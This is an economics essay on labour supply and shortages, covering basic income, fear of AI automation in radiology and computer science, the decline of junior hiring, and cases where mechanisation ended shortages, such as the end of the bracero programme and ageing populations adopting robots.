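Even without other income, people give up something valuable when they take a job. Mas and Pallais (2019), in *Labor Supply and the Value of Non-work Time*, measured this by offering job applicants randomly chosen combinations of pay and hours. They estimate that the leisure and household work an unemployed applicant would lose to a full-time job are worth 60% of the after-tax value of what she would produce. Childcare and the fixed costs of having a job raise this to 72%. In their working paper, they report a similar result from a nationally representative survey.

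If a job pays $1,000 a week after tax and pay equals the value of what the worker produces, she gains only $280 a week by taking it, after counting these costs. If the value of her leisure and household work rose by about 47%, that gain would disappear. She would then turn down the job unless it paid a few hundred dollars more.

Mas and Pallais also found that people respond strongly to pay when they work few hours and more weakly when they already work many. This is consistent with the model, in which, at 20 hours a week, a nurse with other income works about 1% more when her pay rises by 1%, while a nurse who lives on her wages does not change her hours. A hospital that wants to bring back nurses who have stopped working may therefore do better to offer them two shifts a week than to insist on full-time work. But it would need more nurses to cover the same shifts, and each would still have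 to keep her licence and skills up to date.

### Why a large, permanent payment could be different

The model predicts that $2,000 a year, about the size of Alaska's dividend, would shorten the working week of someone paid $25 an hour by about 45 minutes. An extra $12,000 a year would shorten it by 4.6 hours, and $52,000 by 20 hours. Neither the dividend nor the experiment's payments are nearly large enough for most people to give up work comfortably. Some lottery prizes are, and the Swedish study found little sign that larger prizes had a disproportionate effect. But there are few lottery winners, and everything around them stays the same.

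People who receive a temporary payment also have good reasons to keep their jobs, because someone who gives up a career for a three-year payment may struggle to restart it. Someone with an income for life could retire at 55, or decide at 18 that three years of nursing school are not worth the trouble.

Duration may matter less than this suggests, because recipients in the experiment used nearly all of the temporary payment as it arrived, either to buy more or to work less. According to standard theory, they should have spread it over the rest of their lives, saving about 90% of it and spending only about $95 more a month. If people treat a temporary payment as ordinary income, they may respond to a permanent one of the same size in much the same way, at least in the first few years.

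Equitable Growth's *How does unconditional cash affect the labor market?* notes that studies of payments to selected groups may reveal little about how a payment to everyone would affect the whole labour market. A universal payment would raise demand for services, as may have happened in Alaska. People may also enjoy free time more, and find unemployment less embarrassing, when their friends and neighbours have stopped working too.

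How much people work also depends on where the money comes from. In the model, the nurse works 35 hours a week if the government pays her $250 a week from taxes on machines. If it funds the payment with a 20% tax on her wages instead, she works 33.75 hours, because she keeps only $20 of every $25 she earns. Alaska funds its dividend from oil, so its experience is not evidence of how higher taxes affect the amount people work.

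### Whether a basic income would have slowed earlier transitions

A basic income is a regular payment that everyone receives whether or not they work. A May 2026 Hoover Institution essay, apparently by the economist David Henderson, argues that such a payment would have held back earlier changes in the labour market. In 1900, 11.1 million of the 27.6 million people in the American labour force worked in agriculture. Tractors and fertiliser then eliminated most of those jobs, and many of the workers went into manufacturing. The essay argues that if the government had given everyone enough to live on modestly, millions of those workers would have stayed at home, and Americans would have had fewer cars and washing machines.

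The essay makes the same argument about the decline of manufacturing. American factories employed 19.4 million people in 1979 and 12.8 million in 2019, although their output nearly doubled. With a basic income, fewer former factory workers would have taken service jobs, and Americans would have had less medical care and fewer restaurant meals. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* applies this argument to AI. Musk proposed in April 2026 that the federal government send everyone large cheques, and the article replies that this would give people a strong incentive not to work just when they needed to find new jobs.

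The argument is right about the direction of the effect, but the evidence does not support a mass withdrawal from work at the payment levels researchers have studied. Much also depends on whether the payment rises with wages. In the model, a farm worker whose basic income is half of what he could earn by working all the time works 20 hours a week. If factory pay later quadruples and the basic income stays the same, he works 35 hours. If the government raises the basic income in line with pay, he stays at 20. A fixed payment would have delayed the move into factories, whereas one that kept pace with wages would have reduced factory work permanently.

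The effect of a basic income on work also depends on what it replaces. Many existing benefits shrink as people earn more, which the philosopher Matt Zwolinski criticises as working like a very high tax on taking a job. An Econlib post that opposes a basic income because of its cost accepts this criticism. Suppose a displaced clerk receives $250 a week in benefits and would lose all of it if she took a care job that paid $400. She would be only $150 better off, but if the $250 were unconditional, she would gain the full $400. Replacing the old benefit with a basic income might therefore bring her into care work, but it might also lead a nurse who had received no benefits before to reduce her hours.

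A basic income could also help people retrain. The claims handler in the earlier example needed to borrow $40,000 to become a nurse, and $12,000 a year would reduce the loan to $16,000. The American experiment offers only weak evidence of this effect, because recipients in their twenties may have studied a little more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Supporters of a basic income do not accept that displaced workers will find new jobs quickly enough without one. BIEN, a network of basic-income advocates, argues in *AI Is Speeding Up the Deadline for Basic Income* (2026) that AI is changing the labour market faster than existing welfare states can handle. It cites 97,006 job cuts that American employers announced in May 2026, 38,579 of which they attributed to AI. Those cuts are less than 0.1% of the labour force, so they are weak evidence that the welfare system cannot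 cope, though they may be an early sign.

The Hoover essay concedes that its forecast could be wrong. It argues that if AI caused a large net loss of jobs, output would grow so much that the government could afford a basic income then. But a country could lose millions of office jobs and still be short of nurses. A basic income would support office workers who cannot retrain, but it would also allow some nurses to work less. The government could limit this loss of nursing hours by raising nurses' pay faster than the basic income.

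## Fear of automation and the loss of junior jobs

The argument that markets would correct a labour shortage depends on potential workers expecting the work to last and being able to get a first job in it. If either condition fails, a pay rise attracts fewer of them.

### How much extra pay the risk requires

Suppose a school-leaver could start an ordinary job today and keep it for 44 years. Alternatively, she could train for four years without pay and then spend 40 years in an occupation that pays more. Automation might end the extra pay at any time and return her to the ordinary wage. The two choices are equally good when

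p = [(1 − e^(−rT)) / r] / [(e^(−(r+h)T) − e^(−(r+h)N)) / (r+h)]

- p is the pay premium, the extra pay as a share of the ordinary wage.
- T is the length of the training, 4 years.
- N is the time from the start of training to retirement, 44 years.
- r is the interest rate, 0.05, which makes money in distant years count for less.
- h is the risk per year that automation ends the premium, such as 0.1 for 10%.
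- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The first bracket is the cost of training: four years of lost wages, worth 3.63 years' pay today after interest. The second bracket is the value today of receiving an extra ordinary wage every year after training, for as long as the premium lasts. In a safe occupation this is 14.16 years' pay, so the premium must be 3.63 ÷ 14.16, or about 26%. If there is a 10% risk each year that the premium will end, the second bracket falls to 3.65 and the premium must be about 99%. If the ordinary job pays $50,000, the new occupation would have to pay about $63,000 if it were safe, or almost $100,000 with the 10% risk.

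| Risk per year that automation ends the premium | Premium needed for four years of training | Premium needed for one year of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26% | 6% |
| 2% | 36% | 8% |
| 5% | 55% | 11% |
| 10% | 99% | 17% |
| 20% | 246% | 31% |

A student faces the risk as soon as she enrols. If the risk is 10% a year, there is a one in three chance that the premium will have gone before she finishes a four-year course, and a three in four chance that it will have gone by ten years after she qualifies. Fear of automation therefore does most harm to occupations that require long training. It might hardly affect the supply of care assistants but deter most people from a four-year course.

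If a trainee earns half the ordinary wage during training, the premium she needs halves, to 13% in the safe occupation and 50% in the risky one. Age matters less when the risk is high. A displaced worker with 20 years left before retirement needs a premium of 40% in the safe occupation and 109% in the risky one. The second figure is close to the school-leaver's 99% because neither expects the premium to last for decades.

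The formula assumes that the ordinary job is safe. If someone deciding whether to train thinks machines may take that job too, she has less to lose by training and will accept a smaller premium. The formula also leaves out course fees and any dislike of risk, both of which raise the premium she needs.

People respond to the risk they perceive, even if they are wrong about it. Fear may also make existing workers more willing to leave their jobs. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asked 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India how much guaranteed income it would take for them to give up their jobs. Those who thought AI was more likely to automate their work would accept somewhat less, although general pessimism could explain both answers.

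### Radiologists after 2016

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them, because AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. According to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), American radiologists train for five or six years after medical school, so a student who believed Hinton would have expected the work to disappear at about the time they qualified.

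Some students do seem to have avoided radiology. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* surveyed 101 medical students in São Paulo. Of the 26 who had at some point considered radiology, 11 had dropped the idea because of AI. In France, radiology fell from the most attractive specialty in 2012 to the seventh in 2017. *Interventional radiology and artificial intelligence in radiology* links this fall to the promotion of AI, but four of those five years came before Hinton spoke.

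American students had also lost interest in radiology before Hinton's advice. An article in Diagnostic Imaging, which cites pay figures from 2015, reports that 55 of 166 training programmes had unfilled posts and that applicants were at a 15-year low. Students told its author they worried about finding a job and about falling pay. Interest recovered after Hinton spoke. Futela, Malhotra and colleagues found in *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates* that competition for posts increased sharply between 2016 and 2018.

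The table tracks training posts in diagnostic radiology, the main branch of radiology. The figures up to 2025 come from the *Matching Plan Committee Notification* of the APDR, the association of American radiology programme directors. Those for 2026 combine the APDR's count of applicants with the results in AuntMinnie (2026), a radiology news site.

| Year | Training posts | Unfilled posts | Posts per 100 applicants |
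|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,099 | 10 | 55 |
| 2020 | 1,146 | 35 | 64 |
| 2023 | 1,176 | 0 | 50 |
| 2025 | 1,230 | 20 | 57 |
| 2026 | 1,268 | 30 | about 62 |

The number of applicants to radiology fell by 15.5% between 2023 and 2026, while applicants to all medical specialties fell by only about 2%. Radiology in particular had become less attractive, and fear of AI is a plausible cause, since language models came into wide use during those years. However, 2023 was a peak, and there were about as few applicants in 2020, before those models existed. In a recent survey of 401 Canadian medical students and trainee doctors, summarised by the software company RT Medical, only 2.5% called AI extremely influential in their view of radiology as a career, while another 57% reported a slight or moderate influence.

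Whatever its cause, the fall in applications did not reduce the number of trainees. There are still about 2,000 applicants for more than 1,200 posts, so programmes can fill nearly all the posts. Including interventional radiology, in which doctors use scans to guide procedures, programmes filled about 1,300 posts for new trainees in 2022 and about 1,440 in 2026.

Training posts limit the supply of radiologists more than student interest does. A programme director told RSNA, the North American radiology society, that it is very hard to add trainees without more federal money. Even so, AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that posts grew by 33% between 2010 and 2025. The number of practising radiologists grew by only 12% between 2010 and 2022, from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people.

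Demand grew faster, with radiologists' caseloads rising by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made scans cheaper and quicker to produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that about 4,300 jobs were advertised in March 2026 and that they took an average of 130 days to fill. Average pay rose 9% in 2025 to $571,000. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in Works in Progress, gives a lower estimate of $520,000, which is 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third over that decade, so much of the increase was inflation.

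Hinton's advice would have made this shortage much worse. If American programmes had stopped taking trainees in 2017, the profession would now be missing five classes of about 1,100 people each, equal to one in seven of the radiologists practising in 2022.

Hinton has since said he meant only image analysis. One study found that radiologists spent 36% of their time on it, and American insurers still generally require a doctor to approve each reading. His forecast was wrong for ten years but may be right about the next ten, and a student who starts training in 2026 will not qualify until the early 2030s. She can reasonably see some risk that the pay premium will not last. But radiologists earn far more than most graduates, and hospitals pay them during their training, so the career remains attractive to many people even if that risk is high. The same fear would much more easily deter people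 from an occupation that offers a 30% premium after four unpaid years of training.

### Why fewer students choose computer science

Computer science is a clearer case of falling enrolment. The number of undergraduates studying it at American four-year institutions was 3.6% lower in autumn 2025 than a year earlier, and 8.4% lower in spring 2026 (National Student Clearinghouse figures, in Fortune, 2026). At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number grew from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 a year later. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in their final year but 34 in the year below (MarketWatch, 2026).

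These students have mostly chosen other subjects rather than given up on college. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6% in autumn 2026. Enrolment in master's programmes fell, but The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) attributes this partly to limits on federal loans and the cost of study, as well as uncertainty about AI in technical fields.

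Students might avoid computer science because they fear what AI will do, or because graduates already struggle to find work. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that hiring of entry-level developers has slowed, so either could explain falling enrolment. If fear of AI were the main cause, enrolment should fall in every subject that leads to jobs exposed to AI. But the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, notes that engineering gained students, even though common measures also classify it as highly exposed. This favours the job-market explanation, although students may judge the risk to engineers differently from the researchers who build those measures.

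The timing in Tennessee supports the same conclusion. Enrolment there kept growing for two years after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and fell only in 2025. Students who read about AI in 2023 and feared for their careers could have switched sooner.

Surveys give stronger evidence that fear affects what students choose to study. Politis' *AI Anxiety Is Pushing College Students to Change Their Majors* cites a Gallup and Lumina Foundation survey in which 13% of bachelor's students and 19% of those on two-year associate degrees said they had changed their field of study because of AI. In a separate survey, 22% of students had changed their major or specialisation because of worries about the job market. Students probably cannot separate the two causes, since many believe AI is why the market is weak.

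Anxiety about AI does not always lead people to leave their field. In *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence*, Farooqi, Pu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 28 computer science students in Toronto and interviewed 25 of them. On a seven-point scale, the students averaged 4.5 for career stress caused by AI, but only 3.2 for having left a field or considered leaving. Many planned to learn more about AI instead. The sample is small and includes only current students, so it misses anyone who had already left or avoided the subject out of fear.

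A fall in computer science enrolment may help to end shortages in other occupations. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs analysis that found students moving from the subjects most exposed to AI to those hardest to automate. Enrolment in welding, construction and mechanical courses has risen in recent years, according to GZERO Media, and students in health care and the natural sciences are the least likely to reconsider their plans because of AI. Fear of automation reduces the supply of scarce workers only when people expect the scarce work itself to be automated, as some did in radiology. Fear that other jobs will be automated gives people another reason to become nurses or electricians.

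Too many students may leave computing. If demand for programmers recovers by the time those students would have graduated, employers will face a shortage of them, as in the cobweb model.

### How fewer beginners become fewer experienced workers

Students who ignore warnings about automation still need a first job, and employers may offer fewer junior jobs once software does the simple tasks. Junior workers later become experienced ones, so a cut in junior hiring eventually reduces the number of experienced workers.

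A hypothetical occupation has 1,600 workers, and careers last 40 years. Each year 40 people join and 40 retire. Workers count as juniors for their first five years, so there are 200 juniors and 1,400 experienced workers. Employers then halve their intake to 20 a year.

| Years after the cut | Juniors, if the cut lasts | Experienced workers, if the cut lasts | Experienced workers, if hiring recovers after five years |
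|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 5 | 100 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 15 | 100 | 1,200 | 1,300 |
| 25 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,300 |

For the first five years, the number of experienced workers does not change, because the juniors hired before the cut are still gaining experience. Employers save money and see no shortage. After that, only 20 people a year replace the 40 who retire. If employers notice in year six and double their intake, the new recruits will not be experienced until year eleven. Even if hiring returns to normal after five years, the workforce will remain 100 people short for decades unless employers later take on more beginners than usual.

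Higher pay for experienced workers can lead some to delay retirement or return from other occupations, but it cannot create people with ten years' experience. It also makes training more expensive, because the people who teach beginners earn more per hour.

*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) models this process inside a firm. AI first takes over tasks that people have written down, which are largely the juniors' tasks, so the firm needs fewer juniors. Juniors can learn judgement only on work AI does not cover, and that work shrinks as AI improves. In the main scenario, demand for juniors reaches its lowest point in 2027 and then recovers, because juniors with AI can do some of the work that once needed experienced staff. From 2032 the firm has fewer experienced workers than it needs. The resulting loss is 1.5% of the firm's work by 2035 and 9% by 2050.

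These dates depend on assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI and how quickly it absorbs expert knowledge, and Catrinescu has no measured rate for the second. Whatever the assumptions, the firm in this model benefits immediately and bears the losses years later, as in the simpler example.

Hiring fewer juniors leads to a shortage only if employers still need experienced workers by the time those juniors would have matured. Employers will not need them if AI can do their work by then. A firm that expects this has little reason to hire beginners, but if it is wrong, nobody will be ready to take over when its older staff retire.

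### Whether AI has already reduced junior hiring

The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses American records from the payroll company ADP to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. According to the August 2026 revision, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This gap was 15% a year earlier, and there is no comparable gap for experienced workers.

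Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The declines occurred in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people use it mostly to assist their own work. Base pay hardly changed, so a student who looked only at salaries would not have known that junior jobs were disappearing.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say that the data cannot establish how much of the gap AI caused. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some of the differences between occupations also began before people widely used generative AI.

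Other researchers have found weaker effects or none:

- Lambert and Schindler found that jobs exposed to AI are often jobs that people can do from home, and that the link between AI and junior hiring weakens once they consider both.
- Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates.
- Arntz and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on young workers in Germany and mostly blame the recession.
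- Ando and colleagues studied job advertisements in 110 economies. Advertisements fell in exposed occupations after the release of ChatGPT, but not significantly more for juniors than for senior staff.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) also cites a study by Johnston and Makridis, who found that employment grew in American sectors more exposed to AI. This is consistent with the payroll evidence, because a growing sector may hire experienced people instead of beginners. Job advertisements on Indeed suggest such a shift. In May 2026, there were 7.5% fewer for entry-level jobs than a year earlier and 14.7% more for senior ones, according to figures collected by Catrinescu. People with more than ten years' experience were the largest group of applicants for the entry-level jobs.

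Together, the studies make it likely that young people in the United States are finding it harder to start a career in exposed occupations, but they don't establish how much of this is due to AI.

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports an experiment that shows which junior jobs are at risk. It surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and in information and professional services. Each manager imagined a lasting need for extra capacity in work that beginners usually do. A random half read that the work was standardised, such as maintaining data or answering routine enquiries. The others read that it required judgement and knowledge of the context, such as handling more complex enquiries. All then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring another beginner, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

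Managers who read about standardised work answered 3.2 on average, and those who read about complex work answered about half a point lower. Managers therefore object more to paying beginners for simple tasks than to beginners themselves. But many beginners learn to do complex tasks by doing simple ones.

Before the experiment, the managers also said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years.

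| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Beginners | Experienced workers |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced workers to supervise the AI, but more firms expected to reduce their hiring of experienced workers than to increase it. If these firms are right, demand for experienced workers may fall along with supply, making a later shortage smaller. Firms whose revenue was falling were the most likely to expect cuts, so some managers may be attributing to AI cuts they would have made anyway. The firms' statements also concern a hypothetical choice and the future, and do not show how many people each firm would hire.

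### Who pays to train a beginner

A firm that foresees a shortage of experienced workers might still not profit from training beginners now, because trained workers can leave. If a software company spends $80,000 teaching a programmer skills that every software company wants, a rival that spent nothing on training can offer her the full value of those skills. The first company must match the offer or lose her, and either way it does not recover its $80,000.

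The economist Gary Becker answered this objection in the early 1960s. The worker gains from skills that she can use anywhere, so she is the one with a reason to pay for them. She can do this by accepting a low wage while she learns. Apprentices and junior lawyers have long paid for their training by doing dull work for less than it is worth.

AI weakens the bargain in which junior workers do dull work in return for training, because it can do that work instead. Suppose training takes two years, after which any firm will pay the worker $90,000 a year. Before AI, the dull work she does during training is worth $50,000 a year to the firm that trains her. Once software can do the same work for $10,000 a year, her work is worth at most $10,000 a year to the firm.

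| Per year of training | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the beginner's simple work | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of experienced staff's time to teach her | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Most the firm can pay her without a loss | $35,000 | −$5,000 |

With AI, she would have to pay the firm $5,000 a year to work there. The training is still a very good investment. If she could otherwise earn $35,000 a year in a shop, two years of training would cost her $80,000 in payments to the firm and lost wages, and she would recover that in about a year and a half on the higher salary. But few 22-year-olds can go two years without wages while paying their employer, banks rarely lend against future wages, and minimum wage laws forbid the arrangement in most jobs.

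In their work on AI and apprenticeship, the economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo point out that if AI also makes experts more productive, becoming an expert is worth more, and a beginner will accept worse terms to get there. A firm can also teach her gradually, so that she stays and works at a modest wage until she has learned everything. Apprenticeship survives if AI raises the value of expertise enough to make up for the simple work it takes away, but fails where AI replaces beginners and does little for experts.

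Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School, studies how the whole economy changes when young workers lose the chance to learn from experienced ones. In Ide's model, automating entry-level work raises output immediately but slows later growth, because each generation passes on less of its skill. Ide roughly estimates that this would lower annual growth in American output per person by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points. AI assistants that give beginners expert advice can make up for part of the loss, but they can also reduce the incentive to learn.

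Becker's argument assumes that firms compete for trained workers until pay equals the full value of their work. Employers with power over pay keep part of that value, which gives them a reason to finance training themselves. In Hamburg, the estimates in *The Wage Elasticity of Recruitment* imply that workers earn roughly three quarters of what they produce. If a trained worker produces $90,000 a year, a firm that keeps the other quarter gains $22,500 for each year the worker stays, and could recover $80,000 spent on training in less than four years. Employers' power over pay can leave posts empty, but it may also help to preserve junior jobs if staff stay long enough.

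### Employers who hire more beginners

Some employers are already acting against the trend. Early in 2026 IBM announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including in jobs that people expect AI to take over. Its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said the company had redesigned those jobs so that junior developers spend less time on routine code and more with customers. She argued that firms that stop hiring beginners will run short of mid-level staff and have to recruit them from competitors at greater cost. People who think markets would correct a shortage expect firms to behave this way when they foresee one.

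Other firms may be doing the same on a smaller scale. In an autumn survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers, cited by Catrinescu, American employers planned to hire 2.4% fewer graduates from the class of 2026. By spring they planned to hire 5.6% more.

Redesigned jobs address the main weakness in the bargain, because employers have a reason to pay beginners who do work AI cannot do. The German experiment supports this, since managers were less willing to replace beginners who did complex work. But such jobs require more from recruits on their first day, so graduates who need simple tasks to learn on may not be hired.

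Many firms would have to act like IBM to maintain the supply of experienced workers. In the occupation of 1,600, suppose employers who account for a tenth of junior hiring triple their intake, from 4 people a year to 12, while the rest halve theirs, from 36 to 18. Total hiring of beginners still falls from 40 a year to 30, and the number of experienced workers eventually falls by a quarter. The firms that cut back can then recruit from those that did not, which gives firms less reason to follow IBM's example.

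Hospitals have a stronger reason to train people when nobody else will. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) describes a scheme at the University of California, San Francisco, where Jones directs workforce training. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners. Employers there made about one hire for every four job advertisements over the past year. Median pay is about $142,000, and the job does not require a bachelor's degree. That pay has not attracted enough people, partly because few young people know the occupation exists. The university now pays the $15,000 cost of an 18-month course for each employee who trains, subsidises their salaries and lets them keep their jobs while they learn.

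The scheme's first class starts this year, so nobody knows yet how many graduates will stay. But the scheme does reduce the risk for trainees, because they keep earning while they train and pay no fees. A small premium is then enough to make the course worthwhile, even for someone who suspects that AI will eventually take over the work.

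## Shortages that end without more workers

A hospital can end a shortage by paying to train more workers, but a shortage can also end because employers need fewer. When pay rises in an occupation that is short of workers, customers buy less of what it produces, and firms look for ways to produce it with less labour. If these responses are strong enough, the posts disappear before many people have retrained, and pay may hardly rise.

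### How demand for scarce workers falls

Suppose a town is short of restaurant staff and restaurants raise wages. Meals become more expensive, so some families eat at home. One restaurant lets customers order from a screen, and another buys sauces from a factory abroad instead of making them. A third installs a machine that washes and stacks the dishes. These changes reduce the number of staff the restaurants want, without bringing anyone into the trade.

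The demand elasticity, η, combines these responses. In a standard formula,

η = s × c + (1 − s) × m

- s is labour's share of the cost of the product.
- c is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%.
- m measures how easily employers can replace workers with machines or other inputs.

If wages are 30% of the cost of growing tomatoes, a 1% pay rise adds 0.3% to the price. Shoppers can easily buy imported tomatoes instead, so the price elasticity of demand for the growers' tomatoes (c) might be 3. If the elasticity of substitution between workers and other inputs (m) is 1, the elasticity of demand for pickers is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6. In home care, wages might be 80% of the cost, c might be 0.5 and m only 0.1, which gives 0.42. If the elasticity of labour supply is 1 in both cases, higher pay would restore 70% of lost home carers but only 38% of lost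 tomato pickers.

Demand for restaurant workers can fall because families can no longer afford to eat out, and those families go without the meal. It can also fall because customers order from a screen instead of a waiter, but they still get the meal.

### The cost of a machine as a ceiling on pay

No employer will pay a worker much more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. Suppose a machine that replaces one warehouse worker costs $180,000, lasts five years and runs for 2,000 hours a year. Ignoring interest, the machine costs $18 an hour. Power and repairs add $4, so the ceiling on the worker's pay is $22 an hour.

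The region's warehouses want 1,000 workers, but only 800 will work for the current $20 an hour. Each 1% rise in pay attracts another eight. Without machines, pay would have to rise by 25%, to $25, to fill every post. (For simplicity, the warehouses need all 1,000 jobs done whatever it costs.)

| Cost of the machine per hour | Pay per hour | Workers | Jobs done by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $25 | 1,000 | 0 |
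| $22 | $22 | 880 | 120 |
| $20 | $20 | 800 | 200 |
| $18 | $18 | 720 | 280 |

The shortage ends in every row. But at a machine cost of $22, pay rises by only 10%, which attracts 80 of the 200 missing workers. At $18, the workforce shrinks, even though the warehouses started with too few workers.

The ceiling on pay depends on how many hours an employer can use the machine. If the warehouse runs it for two shifts a day and it still lasts five years, the cost falls to $13 an hour. A fruit grower who needs it for only 400 hours a year would pay $94 an hour, so harvest machines are worth buying only if each one replaces several pickers. Pay can rise above the ceiling until the machine is on sale and employers can get it delivered.

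### The end of the bracero programme

From 1942 the United States admitted Mexican men, known as braceros, on temporary contracts to work on American farms. The government stopped the programme at the end of 1964, hoping that farms would hire more Americans at higher pay. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) studied the effects of excluding almost half a million braceros.

They collected old records of farm pay and employment in each state and measured how much each state's farms had relied on braceros. If the policy had worked as intended, pay and the number of American farm workers should have grown faster in states that lost many braceros, such as California, than in states that had few or none. They found no significant difference. This result was inconsistent with a model in which farmers keep the same technology and crops, because losing so many workers would then have raised pay.

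Clemens and colleagues attribute the result to changes in what farmers grew and how they grew it. A tomato harvester was already available, and within a few years California growers were harvesting nearly all their processing tomatoes by machine. Growers of crops without a good machine, such as asparagus and strawberries, produced less. The harvester limited what growers would pay tomato pickers, probably to about what they already earned, so growers had little reason to raise wages.

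An older estimate for one crop is much closer to the textbook prediction. Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017) summarises work on winter melons by the economist Wise, who estimated that pay rose by 67%, total employment fell by 22% and the number of American workers rose to about two and a half times its earlier level. If so, about 31 of every 100 workers had been American, and higher pay would have drawn in 47 more, replacing about two thirds of the 69 braceros who left. Melon prices rose by only 6%.

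Clemens and colleagues regard these figures as a simulation rather than a measurement, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison between states. Still, an average for all farm work could hide a large pay rise in a crop that was hard to mechanise. Some growers may also have hired Mexicans without permits, which would have held pay down without any new machines.

Growers' response to a labour shortage can change over time. Michigan's pickle growers planted fewer cucumbers in 1965 and 1966 because they were short of workers, then expanded again in 1967 as mechanical harvesters spread. The machines restored output without the old workforce.

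The shortage also encouraged invention. *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2023) searched the text of patents to match them to crops. Innovation rose sharply for the crops that had lost the most workers, particularly in technology for labour-intensive tasks. But changes in farm values indicate that, even with the new technology, the owners were worse off than if they had kept the workers.

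### Ageing, robots and scarce young workers

Ageing populations provide a broader test than farm machines, which could be a special case. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) argue in *Demographics and Automation* that ageing creates a shortage of middle-aged workers for manual production jobs, because older people tend to do other kinds of work. Manufacturers respond by buying robots.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries whose populations aged faster invented and adopted more robots and other automation. Within the United States, areas that aged faster had more businesses connected with robotics. The response was stronger in industries that relied heavily on middle-aged workers and in those where machines could do more of the work. This pattern supports their explanation that a scarcity of middle-aged workers encourages automation, because wealth alone would give a country no particular reason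 to put robots where those workers had been.

*Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such responses can make up for a shortage of young people in a whole economy. Annual births worldwide fell from 3.78 per 100 people in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025, according to the Stone Center's *Birth Rates and Economic Growth* (2026). The study found that output per working-age adult grew faster in countries with lower birth rates, and that pay grew faster in American areas with lower birth rates. Total output and total earnings were no lower than elsewhere, even though there were fewer young workers.

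Acemoglu and colleagues found that better education, more women in paid work and the decline of farming did not explain the pattern, nor did having fewer workers share the same buildings and equipment. Countries and regions with low birth rates produced more patents for labour-saving inventions. The researchers also compared countries by how many soldiers and civilians they lost in the Second World War, because those deaths reduced the number of young people for reasons unrelated to later economic conditions. The comparison suggested that the loss of young people mattered, rather than a smaller population in itself.

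These results partly support the market argument, since pay did rise where young workers were scarce. But the extra output came from technology rather than more workers. Firms also had plenty of time to respond, because a fall in births takes about twenty years to affect the labour market. They get much less warning of a shortage that begins when AI suddenly raises demand for electricians.

National totals can also hide a service where technology did not help. The countries that most need labour-saving inventions will also have many old people to look after. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* notes that China, Japan and South Korea have some of the lowest birth rates on record and expect much older workforces by mid-century. If robots end a shortage of factory workers there, Baumol's mechanism may shift still more demand towards care.

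### Which scarce jobs machines can fill

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, projects that the American labour force will shrink by about 5.9 million people, or 3.7%, by 2032, mainly because workers are ageing and retiring. It expects AI to have most of its effect in well-paid office work, where shortages will be less of a problem, and to help least in the parts of the labour market that will lose the most workers. Unemployment and shortages would therefore both increase.

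The projection concerns AI tools, which are mostly software. Capable robots would change it, because many of the jobs that software cannot do are manual. Robots are most likely to do these jobs in factories and warehouses, where an employer can arrange the building around the machine and run it day and night. A home-care robot would have to handle a different kitchen and staircase at every visit, and could injure someone if it made a mistake. It would need to be more capable than a factory robot, so it would probably cost more per hour of useful work.

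However, even modest automation can greatly reduce a shortage in care. In Fan's data, AI could do 8% of the tasks of licensed practical nurses. If those tasks take up 8% of their time, 920 nurses with AI could do the work of 1,000 without it. A region that needs 1,000 nurses and has 900 would then be short of only 20. Unlike cancelling posts, this does not reduce the care that patients receive.

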